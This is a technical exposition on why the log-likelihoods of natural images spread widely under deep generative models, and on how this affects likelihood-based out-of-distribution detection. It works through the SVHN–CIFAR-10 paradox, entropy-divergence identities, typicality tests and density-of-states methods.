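Measuring whether the log-likelihoods of natural images concentrate requires a value for each image, but papers usually report averages. Guth and colleagues measured individual log-likelihoods with a density model related to diffusion models. They trained it on ImageNet64, a version of the ImageNet photograph collection at 64 × 64 pixels, and examined the 50,000 test images in greyscale, so d = 4,096.

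They report log-likelihoods in decibels per dimension, 10 log₁₀ p(x) divided by d. One decibel is 0.332 bits. The test images have an average log-likelihood of 11.4 decibels per dimension, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the density is constant across the small cell around each stored image, this is an average surprisal of 4.2 bits per dimension.

The individual values spread widely around this average. A Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, fits them well, with location 9.57 and scale 3.17 decibels per dimension. The table below gives the standard deviation and the middle 90% that these parameters imply, and compares them with those of a Gaussian that has the same number of coordinates.

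| Spread of the log-likelihood | ImageNet, decibels per dimension | ImageNet, bits per dimension | Gaussian, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.1 | 1.35 | 0.016 |
| Width of the middle 90% | 12.9 | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| Range over 50,000 images | 34.4 | 11.4 | 0.14 |

The standard deviation is about 3,800 nats per image. For a log-concave density with 4,096 coordinates, it could be at most 64 nats. The ImageNet standard deviation is about 60 times that limit and comparable to d itself. It is also somewhat larger than that of the two-scale Gaussian, whose groups lie 1 bit per dimension from the mean.

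The full range is harder to interpret than the standard deviation. The cell around a stored 8-bit image has a side of 1/256, so a density that is constant over the cell cannot exceed 24.1 decibels per dimension without giving that image a probability above 1. The top of the measured range is well above this limit, and the log-densities of images over the limit cannot be converted directly into probabilities of stored files. According to the Gumbel fit, these images make up only about 1% of the test set, so they widen the range but do not explain the spread of the rest.

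For images with 4,096 coordinates and 256 grey levels, the martingale term has a standard deviation of at most 0.125 bits per dimension. If the measured spread is roughly right, nearly all of it must come from differences between the images' conditional entropies.

#### How far to trust the measurement

Standard training teaches a diffusion model the slope of the log-density at each point, but slopes alone can leave the relative heights of separate regions undetermined. Guth and colleagues demonstrated this using a two-scale Gaussian with 1,000 coordinates and scales 1 and 4. A model that learned only the slopes in space got the log-density wrong, even after they corrected its overall normalization. The data lay near two spheres, one for each scale, with no data between them to determine their relative heights.

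Their method adds a second training objective for how the log-density changes as the data become noisier. With enough noise the two groups merge, so following the log-density through the noisy versions determines how much it differs between the groups. The model trained this way recovered the true log-density of the two-scale Gaussian. This is reassuring because an error in that difference could create or hide a spread proportional to d.

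The true density of ImageNet images is unknown, so Guth and colleagues trained separate models on two non-overlapping sets of training images and compared the log-likelihoods they gave to the same images. With 100,000 images in each set, the two models differed by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, while typical differences between images were about 10. The choice of training images therefore does not explain the spread in log-likelihood across images.

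The two models could still share a bias, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge. They have no proof that a low training loss implies an accurate log-density, and their densities are only approximately normalized. The average surprisal of colour ImageNet64 images is 3.36 bits per dimension, comparable to that of other good models, which indirectly supports the estimates. A wrong log-density could match that average. But if the true standard deviation were as small as a Gaussian's, the errors would have to vary systematically with image content and account for almost all of the observed spread.

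#### What makes an image likely

The images with the highest likelihood show small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of dense texture. Changing an image's brightness has little effect on its log-likelihood, while raising its contrast lowers it. One would expect this pattern from the chain rule, because after a few pixels of blank background, many more are likely to follow and each is easy to predict, whereas dense foliage remains unpredictable throughout.

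The Gumbel shape also suggests that images differ in some factor that affects the whole image. If the surprisal were a sum of many independent terms, its distribution would be close to Gaussian. Guth and colleagues note that a simple model gives a Gumbel distribution instead. In this model, a point's direction is chosen at random and its distance from the origin is drawn from an exponential distribution. This resembles the two-scale Gaussian with a continuous range of scales, since the one distance sets the size of all the coordinates. The log-density contains d − 1 times the logarithm of the distance, so its spread grows in proportion to d. The model's Gumbel scale is about 1 nat per dimension, compared with 0.73 for the fit to ImageNet.

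Low-likelihood photographs can be common for the same reason that strong patches are. The test set contains images whose densities differ by a factor of about 10^14,000. Regions of low density must therefore have enormously larger volumes, because otherwise a sample of 50,000 would never include low-density images. Guth and colleagues found matching evidence near individual images. The density stays high over a sizeable distance in nearly all directions around a textured image, but in far fewer directions around a sparse one.

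The same measurement on CIFAR-10 and CelebA also gave broad distributions with a longer tail towards high likelihood, though the Gumbel fit was less precise. In CelebA, some of the images at the low end were corrupted files. In CIFAR-10, the exceptions at the high end were grey images, which are still inliers in this colour data set. The red, green and blue values of each pixel in a grey image are equal, so the other two are almost fully predictable from the first.

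Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, used this spread to evaluate artificial image collections. They computed log-likelihoods with the ImageNet density model of Guth and colleagues and compared each collection's whole distribution with that of real photographs. Their measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 0.5, which was the score for Gaussian noise. Images from a diffusion model with strong guidance, which pushes generation towards a requested class, scored 0.138, and their log-likelihoods varied less than those of real photographs. Medium guidance gave a score of 0.088.

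Across nine artificial image collections, networks trained on collections with a closer match learned better features for recognizing ImageNet classes (rank correlation −0.87 between mismatch and accuracy). This suggests that the variation in likelihood reflects something real about photographs. However, the scores come from the same density model, so they don't measure the spread independently, and nine collections are a small sample.

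In a study of other diffusion models, *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found a 97% correlation between a model's log-likelihood estimates and the amount of information in an image. They measured this on FFHQ-256, a collection of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. To look for images with higher likelihoods than the models normally generate, they started from a partly denoised image and replaced the usual random steps with a deterministic path that approximately seeks the most probable completion.

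Paths that started at high noise gave blank images, those that started at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, and those that started at low noise gave blurry photographs. These images had far higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, although the training sets contained no cartoons and the usual sampling procedure never returned such images in practice.

The log-likelihoods of ordinary images can therefore vary widely even when ordinary sampling misses a region of still higher density. Draws from the two-scale Gaussian, for example, form two widely separated groups, and both miss the denser region at the origin, as draws from a single Gaussian do.

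## Flagging low likelihood, and the outliers that score high

Bishop's threshold rule misses any outlier that scores higher than most inliers. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found whole datasets of such outliers. This happens partly because the average log-likelihood of a set of outliers depends on the set's entropy as well as on how badly the model fits it. The rule can therefore fail even when the log-likelihoods of inliers concentrate.

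### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, then measured the average surprisal of images from the same dataset and from an outlier dataset (SVHN or MNIST). They also trained Glow on each outlier dataset.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
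| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

Under the CIFAR-10 model, a house number has a surprisal about 3,300 bits lower than a CIFAR-10 test photograph, on average. The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. SVHN also scored higher than the training data under models trained on CelebA and ImageNet. The same effect appeared with PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder for both pairs in the table. But a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

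Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the cause in the two terms of the flow's log-likelihood. SVHN images had slightly lower log-densities at the transformed point z than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their volume terms were higher by more than this difference. They therefore built a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image, and SVHN still scored higher. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the result. Stopping training earlier would not have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

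### The argument from means and variances

To explain the gap, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density near a point x₀ by a second-order Taylor expansion. If inliers and outliers both have mean x₀, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( K (Σ_Q − Σ_P) )

P and Q are the inlier and outlier distributions, Σ_P and Σ_Q are their covariance matrices, and K is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀. If log p curves downwards in every direction, a dataset packed more tightly around x₀ gets a higher average score.

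For the constant-volume Glow, this expression reduces to a sum over the three colour channels. Each term multiplies a non-negative weight by the difference between CIFAR-10's pixel variance and SVHN's (CIFAR-10 minus SVHN). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and variances summed over all 1,024 pixels, the three channel totals are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, so the predicted sign is the same whatever weights the model learns. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also confirmed that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raises the likelihood of both datasets.

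They call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near x₀, but real images lie far from the average image. The final formula also ignores correlations between pixels.

### Entropy plus divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an exact identity. If the outliers have density q and the model has density p, adding and subtracting log q(x) gives

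E_Q[log p(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log( q(x)/p(x) )] = −H(Q) − D(Q‖p)

H(Q) is the entropy of the outliers. D(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outliers from the model, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In data compression, H(Q) is the average code length for outliers under the best code, and D(Q‖p) is the average extra length from using a code designed for the model's distribution.

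The same identity holds for inliers, so outliers have the higher average log-likelihood when

H(Q) + D(Q‖p) < H(P) + D(P‖p)

A perfect model makes D(P‖p) zero, but the inequality can still hold if the outliers' entropy is low enough. Training can reduce D(P‖p) but has no effect on either entropy.

The 2018 results give a lower limit on the divergence. The Glow model trained on SVHN encodes SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy is at most that, apart from sampling error. The CIFAR-10 model encodes the same images at 2.389 bits per dimension, so at least 0.332 of those bits must be divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits the house numbers in SVHN poorly, yet it gives them a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 test images, which it encodes at 3.464 bits per dimension.

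Constant images are a more extreme case. They come in only 256³ possible colours, so their entropy is at most 24 bits per image, and almost all of their surprisal of about 1,800 bits is divergence.

Nobody knows how much of the 3.464 bits is the entropy of CIFAR-10 and how much is estimation error, which could explain the gap instead. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer from CIFAR-10's greater visual complexity that it has the higher entropy. They did not measure the entropy, because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

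Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images to raise the entropy of these outliers. They scored the noisy images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.6 grey levels.

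The identity gives nearly the same crossing point. A noisy image has at least the entropy of the noise, which at this level is log₂(2.56 × √(2πe)), or 3.4 bits per dimension. Even before any divergence is added, this is close to the 3.464 bits per dimension of CIFAR-10 test images in the 2018 experiment.

An image's subject contributes little to these totals. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that with ten classes, a model that ignores the class label loses at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the surprisal of an image is thousands of nats. They trained a version of Glow that gives an image a separate likelihood for each class. Switching from the correct class to the most probable wrong one changed an image's log-likelihood by much less than log-likelihoods varied between images.

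They also blended pairs of images from different classes. Blended MNIST digits had far lower likelihoods than real digits, but blended CIFAR-10 photographs had higher likelihoods than the originals. Averaging two independent images halves the variance of each pixel, which is enough to raise the likelihood even under a perfect Gaussian model.

### Outliers with half the variance

Suppose the inliers follow a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 coordinates and the model is exactly right. Each outlier is the average of two independent inliers, so its coordinates have variance 0.5. The log-likelihood is a constant minus |x|²/2, which has mean d/2 for inliers and d/4 for outliers. Outliers therefore score d/4 = 768 nats higher on average, while the standard deviation of the inliers' log-likelihoods is only 39 nats.

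In the identity, the outliers' entropy is (d/2) log 2 = 1,065 nats lower than the inliers', and their divergence from the model, 297 nats, offsets only part of that difference.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often outliers score higher than inliers, which the average difference alone does not determine. If outliers score higher by μ on average, and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two groups' log-likelihoods, a random outlier scores no higher than a random inlier with probability at most σ²/μ². Here σ² is 1,536 + 384 = 1,920, so the AUROC is at most 0.0033, and the true value is far smaller. A threshold set to flag 5% of inliers would catch practically none of the outliers.

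Concentration makes this failure more complete because the inlier and outlier scores overlap less as their spreads narrow. The outliers lie near a sphere of radius 39.2, well inside the inliers' shell. Their scores are about 20 inlier standard deviations above the inlier mean, so they are easy to tell apart from the inliers, but a one-sided test flags only low scores.

If the variances are swapped, so that the model and inliers have variance 0.5 and the outliers have variance 1, the outliers score 1,536 nats lower on average and the test flags nearly all of them. SVHN and CIFAR-10 show the same asymmetry.

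A wide spread of inlier scores causes a separate problem. In the two-scale source, inliers are noise patches of scale 1/2 or 2 with equal probability. If the outliers are patches of scale 1, a perfect model scores them about 3,100 nats below the faint inliers and about 1,150 nats above the strong ones. Their average log-likelihood is lower than that of the inliers, as Bishop's rule requires, but they outscore half of the inliers, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold that flags 5% of inliers flags only strong patches and misses the outliers.

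### A plain Gaussian fitted to pixels

Wang and colleagues compared several outlier tests using deep autoregressive networks, variational autoencoders and a multivariate Gaussian fitted directly to pixel values. The Gaussian's only parameters are the average image and the covariances between pixel values. The inliers came from CIFAR-10, CelebA or TinyImageNet and the outliers from CIFAR-10, CelebA or SVHN, all at 32 × 32 pixels.

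With CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, the one-sided test had an AUROC of 0.16 under the autoregressive network and 0.02 under the Gaussian. An AUROC of 0.02 means that the SVHN house number had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in 98% of pairs. The variational autoencoders were in between, with AUROCs of 0.09 for a 64-dimensional code and 0.04 for a 512-dimensional code.

For a Gaussian model, the second-order argument is exact. If the model has mean m and covariance Σ, matching those of the inliers, the average surprisal of outliers with mean m_Q and covariance Σ_Q exceeds that of the inliers by

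½ [ Tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_Q) + (m_Q − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m_Q − m) − d ]

When this is negative, the outliers score higher. The trace sums the ratio of the outliers' variance to the inliers' variance over d uncorrelated directions in image space. In photographs, many of these directions correspond to fine detail. Each counts equally in the sum, however little it affects what a person sees, so a set of smoother images can have a trace well below d. Images of house numbers contain large areas of nearly uniform colour, which probably explains much of the 0.02.

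Models that are not deep can also fail in this way, and in this comparison the Gaussian failed more badly than the deep models. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to doubt whether the failures come from undesirable properties of deep generative models. That seems right, but a Gaussian is also a very poor model of photographs, so its result cannot establish that the true density of CIFAR-10 images is higher at house numbers.

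### Tests of newer models

Newer pixel-based models still show the effect. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tested flow matching, a method related to diffusion that trains a network to carry noise smoothly to images and back. Kim and Yoon also tested residual flows, an older type of normalizing flow. The table gives the AUROC of the one-sided test in these studies and in the 2020 comparison.

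| Inliers | Outliers | Autoregressive, Wang and colleagues | Plain Gaussian, Wang and colleagues | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon | Flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.00 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
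| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | CelebA | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SVHN outscores the inliers under every model, while the results for CIFAR-10 against CelebA depend heavily on the model. The result for the other well-known pair, FashionMNIST against MNIST, is less stable. Kim and Yoon obtained an AUROC of 0.88, so most digits scored lower than clothing, contrary to the 2018 result. They had enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey values into three colour channels, which may explain some of the difference.

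Bomatter and colleagues also scored distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, in which the subject matter stays the same. Their flow-matching model gave an AUROC of 0.19 for altered contrast, 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.26 for motion blur, so these images usually scored higher than undistorted photographs. For four kinds of added noise, the AUROC rounded to 1.00. These results fit the entropy explanation, because blurring removes fine variation from a set of images and noise adds it.

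In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment, the images with the highest and lowest likelihoods all came from CIFAR-10. The flow-matching model therefore has both problems, high-scoring outliers and a wide spread of inlier scores.

### Where low likelihood does find outliers

The effect seems to be much rarer in tables of ordinary measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on 47 such datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Flagging low likelihood gave an average AUROC of 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods they compared.

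However, they count a dataset as a failure only if most other methods beat the flow by a clear margin. They did not count a yeast dataset on which the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, because most other methods also scored below 0.5.

They attribute the difference from images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. The number of dimensions matters in the half-variance example, where the AUROC is almost zero with 3,072 coordinates but 1/3 with two.

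Another approach fits the density to a representation of the image other than its pixels. Ding and colleagues passed images through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, and trained a diffusion model on those features. With features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images mostly scored lower than CIFAR-10 images, as the rule requires. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports competitive results on CIFAR-10 for densities from latent diffusion models, which work on compressed codes.

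The results depend heavily on the encoder. With ImageNet photographs as inliers and iNaturalist photographs of wildlife and plants as outliers, Ding and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.99 using features from the DINOv2 encoder, and 0.41 using features from MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

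## Flagging distance from the average, for one point and for batches

Outliers can have higher or lower log-likelihoods than ordinary data, so a two-sided test flags log-likelihoods that are far from the inlier average in either direction. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues built such a test for batches of M images, with M = 1 as a special case. They call it a typicality test because a batch passes if its average surprisal is within ε of the entropy, as in the definition of the typical set.

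### The typicality test

Neither the entropy of a deep generative model nor a suitable margin has a known formula. The test estimates both from data:

1. Average the surprisal of all the training images. This average, Ĥ, stands in for the entropy.
2. From ordinary images kept out of training, draw 50 batches of M images at random, with replacement. For each batch, record the distance between its average surprisal and Ĥ.
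3. Set ε to the 99th percentile of these 50 distances.
4. Flag a new batch if the distance between its average surprisal and Ĥ exceeds ε.

Statisticians call the resampling in step 2 the bootstrap. Steps 1 to 3 can be run before the new batch arrives, but each batch size needs its own threshold. The 99th percentile is meant to give a false positive rate of 1%, but the measured rates ranged from 0 to 5%.

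Strictly, the model's entropy is the average surprisal of images that the model itself generates. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating Ĥ from generated images, but the test did worse. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged no batches of NotMNIST letters even at M = 25, whereas it flagged all of them when Ĥ came from the training images. The researchers attributed this mostly to generated images having more widely spread surprisals.

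The two estimates also measure different quantities. By the identity in the previous section, the average over training images estimates H(P) + D(P‖p), the inliers' entropy plus their divergence from the model. So in practice the test checks whether a batch's average log-likelihood is close to the training data's. If the model is imperfect, this is not the same as checking whether the batch belongs to the model's typical set.

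### What averaging adds

If the surprisal of an inlier has standard deviation σ, the average over M independent inliers has standard deviation σ/√M. If the outliers have the same spread but their mean lies one σ away, the two means are √M standard deviations of the batch average apart. A two-sided test with a 1% false positive rate flags averages more than 2.58 standard deviations from the inlier mean. If the averages follow a Gaussian, the test catches 6% of single outliers (M = 1), 72% of outlier batches at M = 10 and 99% at M = 25.

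The first row below gives this calculation, and the others give the share of outlier batches that Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged.

| Model and training set | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, gap of one σ | – | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variational autoencoder, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
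| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The rates for Glow on NotMNIST are close to the calculated ones, so the average score of the letters is probably about one standard deviation from that of the clothing. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a rate of 0.42 at M = 2 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. With that gap and equal spreads, the test would flag a single SVHN image only about 19% of the time, and less often if SVHN scores vary less than CIFAR-10 scores. The perfect rates at M = 10 and M = 25 come largely from averaging scores over the batch.

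### Outliers with the same average

As a batch of outliers grows, its average surprisal approaches H(Q) + D(Q‖p). If that sum equals the inliers' average, a larger batch does not help detect the outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a similar limit. Their test works for large enough batches unless the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's. They add that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which is more likely to contain the outliers' typical set.

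The averages coincide for PixelCNN on NotMNIST. The histograms of log-likelihoods for letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly, and the test flags 1% of letter batches at every batch size, a lower rate than the 3% to 5% of clothing batches it flags by mistake. With the variational autoencoder, the test easily detects the same letters in batches of two. Whether the averages coincide therefore depends on the model as well as the two datasets.

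The same problem occurs when Glow is trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images had an average surprisal closer to that of the training faces than new faces did, so any threshold on this distance that flagged the CIFAR-10 images would flag new faces too.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. On the Gaussian assumptions above, this corresponds to a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, and catching 99% of batches would take about 1,200 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues were not surprised, since they regard CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100. However, *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two sets have no classes in common, though both come from one larger collection of small photographs. This shared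 origin would explain the similar scores just as well.

Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, proved a bound on the chance that a batch of M outliers passes the test, assuming that the model is exactly right. Its main term is

exp( −M [ D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P) − 3ε ] )

The first three terms in the brackets are the difference between the outliers' average surprisal and the inliers'. The bound therefore shrinks with M only if the outliers have a lower average log-likelihood than the inliers. It gives no guarantee for outliers with a higher average log-likelihood, such as images of house numbers under a model trained on CIFAR-10, even though the test detects batches of them in practice.

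Laine and Tomlin also examined what happens when the model is slightly wrong. They fitted mixtures of 20 Gaussians to data from a mixture of the same form, with 20 well-separated components in 100 dimensions. The fitted models used only about 12 of their 20 components, so some components covered several groups of data and the empty space between them. Almost all the true data fell inside the models' typical sets for single points, but only about 40% of the points drawn from a fitted model fell inside the true typical set. A typicality test based on such a model accepts points from the empty space between groups.

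### A lone outlier in a batch

The batch test checks whether M images, taken together, come from the training distribution. It can't identify which image is odd, so flagging a batch flags its ordinary images too. If one image in a batch of 100 lies k standard deviations from the inlier mean, it moves the batch average by kσ/100. The batch average has a standard deviation of σ/10, so the shift is only k/10 standard deviations of that average. The outlier would have to lie about 26 standard deviations from the mean for the test to flag the batch half the time. A house-number image 1.7 standard deviations away raises the chance of a flag from 1.0% to 1.1%.

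For some purposes the batch is the right unit. *CULT* (Daniels-Koch, 2022) trained a variational autoencoder on a stream of images that switched from FashionMNIST to MNIST. The program had to detect the switch to protect what it had learned about clothing. It fitted a Gaussian to the hidden codes of each batch and measured how far this Gaussian diverged from the standard one. At the switch, the likelihood rose, as in the 2018 experiments, but the divergence also jumped, which revealed the new source. This score uses the codes rather than the likelihood, but it also needs a batch, because one image cannot give the mean and spread of a set of codes.

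### Two-sided tests on single images

Wang and colleagues included a two-sided test for single images, but only as a baseline. It measures the distance from the inlier median, and the table gives its AUROC.

| Inliers | Outliers | Autoregressive network | Plain Gaussian | Autoencoder, 64-dimensional code | Autoencoder, 512-dimensional code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
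| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two-sided test does far better than the one-sided test in all the SVHN comparisons. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN under the autoregressive network, the one-sided test had an AUROC of 0.16. But the two-sided test does worse when outliers have low likelihoods. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the same network's AUROC falls from 0.88 with the one-sided test to 0.77 with the two-sided test.

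With the plain Gaussian, the spread of the inliers makes the two-sided test less accurate than a reversed one-sided test. House numbers outscored CIFAR-10 photographs in 98% of pairs, so reversing the one-sided test would give an AUROC of 0.98. The two-sided test reaches 0.76. In the 22% of pairs that account for the difference, the photograph lies further below the median than the house number lies from it, so the two-sided test ranks the photograph as more suspicious.

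A bound from Morningstar and colleagues separates the two things that can push inliers away from the entropy. If the data come from P and the model is p, the chance that the average surprisal of M inliers misses H(P) by ε or more is at most

[ D(P‖p)² + V/M ] / ε²

where V is here the variance of the inliers' surprisal under the model. Better training can shrink the first term and a larger batch shrinks the second. For a single image and a perfect model, V/ε² remains, which is the Chebyshev bound for n = 1.

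### An outlier with exactly average likelihood

The two-scale Gaussian of the earlier section, whose noise patches have scale 1/2 or 2, shows how badly a two-sided test can fail even when the model is perfect. No draw has a surprisal near the entropy, but some points do. Close to the faint sphere the faint component supplies nearly all of the density, so the surprisal is

(d/2) log(2π) − d log 2 + 2|x|² + log 2

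and the entropy is (d/2) log(2π) + d/2 + log 2. The two are equal when

|x|² = d(1/2 + log 2)/2 ≈ 0.60d

For d = 3,072, every point on the sphere of radius 42.8 has exactly the average log-likelihood, but patches almost never fall near it. Faint patches lie near radius 27.7 and strong ones near 110.9. The chance that a faint patch lands as far out as the sphere, or a strong one as far in, is below 10^(−344).

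Independent Gaussian noise with scale 0.77 produces points whose surprisal is within a few hundred nats of the entropy, while every inlier's surprisal is about 2,129 nats away from it. A test that measures distance from the average therefore ranks every one of these outliers as more ordinary than every inlier, and its AUROC is practically zero. The one-sided test would reach 0.5. Measuring from the median does not fix this, because with two equal groups of inliers, the sample median usually lies in one group, which makes the other group look more suspicious than the outliers.

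Batches of these outliers also pass, because their average surprisal equals the entropy at every batch size M. A test that uses more than the average could catch them. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of log-likelihoods in a batch with that of the training data. With ImageNet as the training set, CIFAR-10 as the outliers and M = 25, it flagged 89% of batches, while the typicality test flagged 74%. At M = 2 it flagged no batches in any experiment, because two values give very little information about a distribution.

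### Density of states

Morningstar and colleagues' method, density of states estimation, can test a single image and does not use the average. It estimates how common each log-likelihood value is among inliers and flags images whose value is rare. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity, such as energy.

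For the standard Gaussian, the answer is exact. Let v be the surprisal of a draw minus the surprisal at the origin. The density of v is

e^(−v) v^(d/2 − 1) / Γ(d/2)

where Γ(d/2), the gamma function, makes the total probability one. The factor e^(−v) is the falling density of the Gaussian, and the power of v comes from the growing volume at larger distances. Their product peaks at v = d/2 − 1, or 1,535 nats for 3,072 coordinates. At the origin, where v = 0, the density of v is zero, so the method would flag that point.

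A trained model has no such formula, so Morningstar and colleagues compute the log-likelihoods of the training images and smooth their histogram, a technique called kernel density estimation. They do this for several statistics of the model. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the log-density of the transformed point z and the volume term. An image's score is the sum of the logarithms of the estimated densities, which treats the statistics as independent. A second version avoids this assumption by drawing a boundary around the training images in the space of all the statistics.

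The method can fail if the model has memorized its training images, because their statistics then differ from those of new images. Morningstar and colleagues found extreme memorization in both Glow and variational autoencoders until they changed the training, for example by penalizing large weights in Glow.

Estimating the density of the log-likelihood solves the problem with the two-scale Gaussian. The histogram has two narrow peaks with a gap between them, and a point at 0.60d falls in the gap.

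The extra statistics solve a different problem. In a flow, the log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, and an outlier can have an ordinary total because one term is unusually low and the other unusually high. Morningstar and colleagues found this for CIFAR-10 images under a Glow trained on CelebA. The single-image typicality test had an AUROC of only about 0.6, but a plot of one term against the other clearly separates the CIFAR-10 images from the faces. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the overlap in log-likelihood to a "fundamental limitation" in the likelihoods of deep generative models. For this pair of datasets, at least, the model did contain the information needed to tell them apart, and the tests lost it by adding the two terms.

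The following AUROCs are for single images under Glow models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | Low likelihood | Distance from average | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The comparison changes two things, since the last column uses both estimated densities and additional statistics. For photographs, the additional statistics probably matter more. Guth and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of ImageNet photographs form one broad hump without a gap, so most outliers near the average would have log-likelihoods that are common among these photographs.

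CIFAR-100 remains almost undetectable. Upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs also remain almost undetectable, with an AUROC of 0.53, because flipping an image barely changes any of the three statistics.

Poorly chosen statistics can weaken the test, but how much depends on their kind. When Morningstar and colleagues added 10,000 meaningless random statistics to their test of FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC fell by only about 1%. Adding about 80 statistics on which every outlier looked typical lowered it by the same amount.

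### The gradient of the log-likelihood

Another statistic is the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image, which measures how steeply the log-density changes around x. If the log-density falls steeply, the region of high density around x is small and may hold little probability. A large gradient therefore counts as a sign that x is atypical, even where the density is high.

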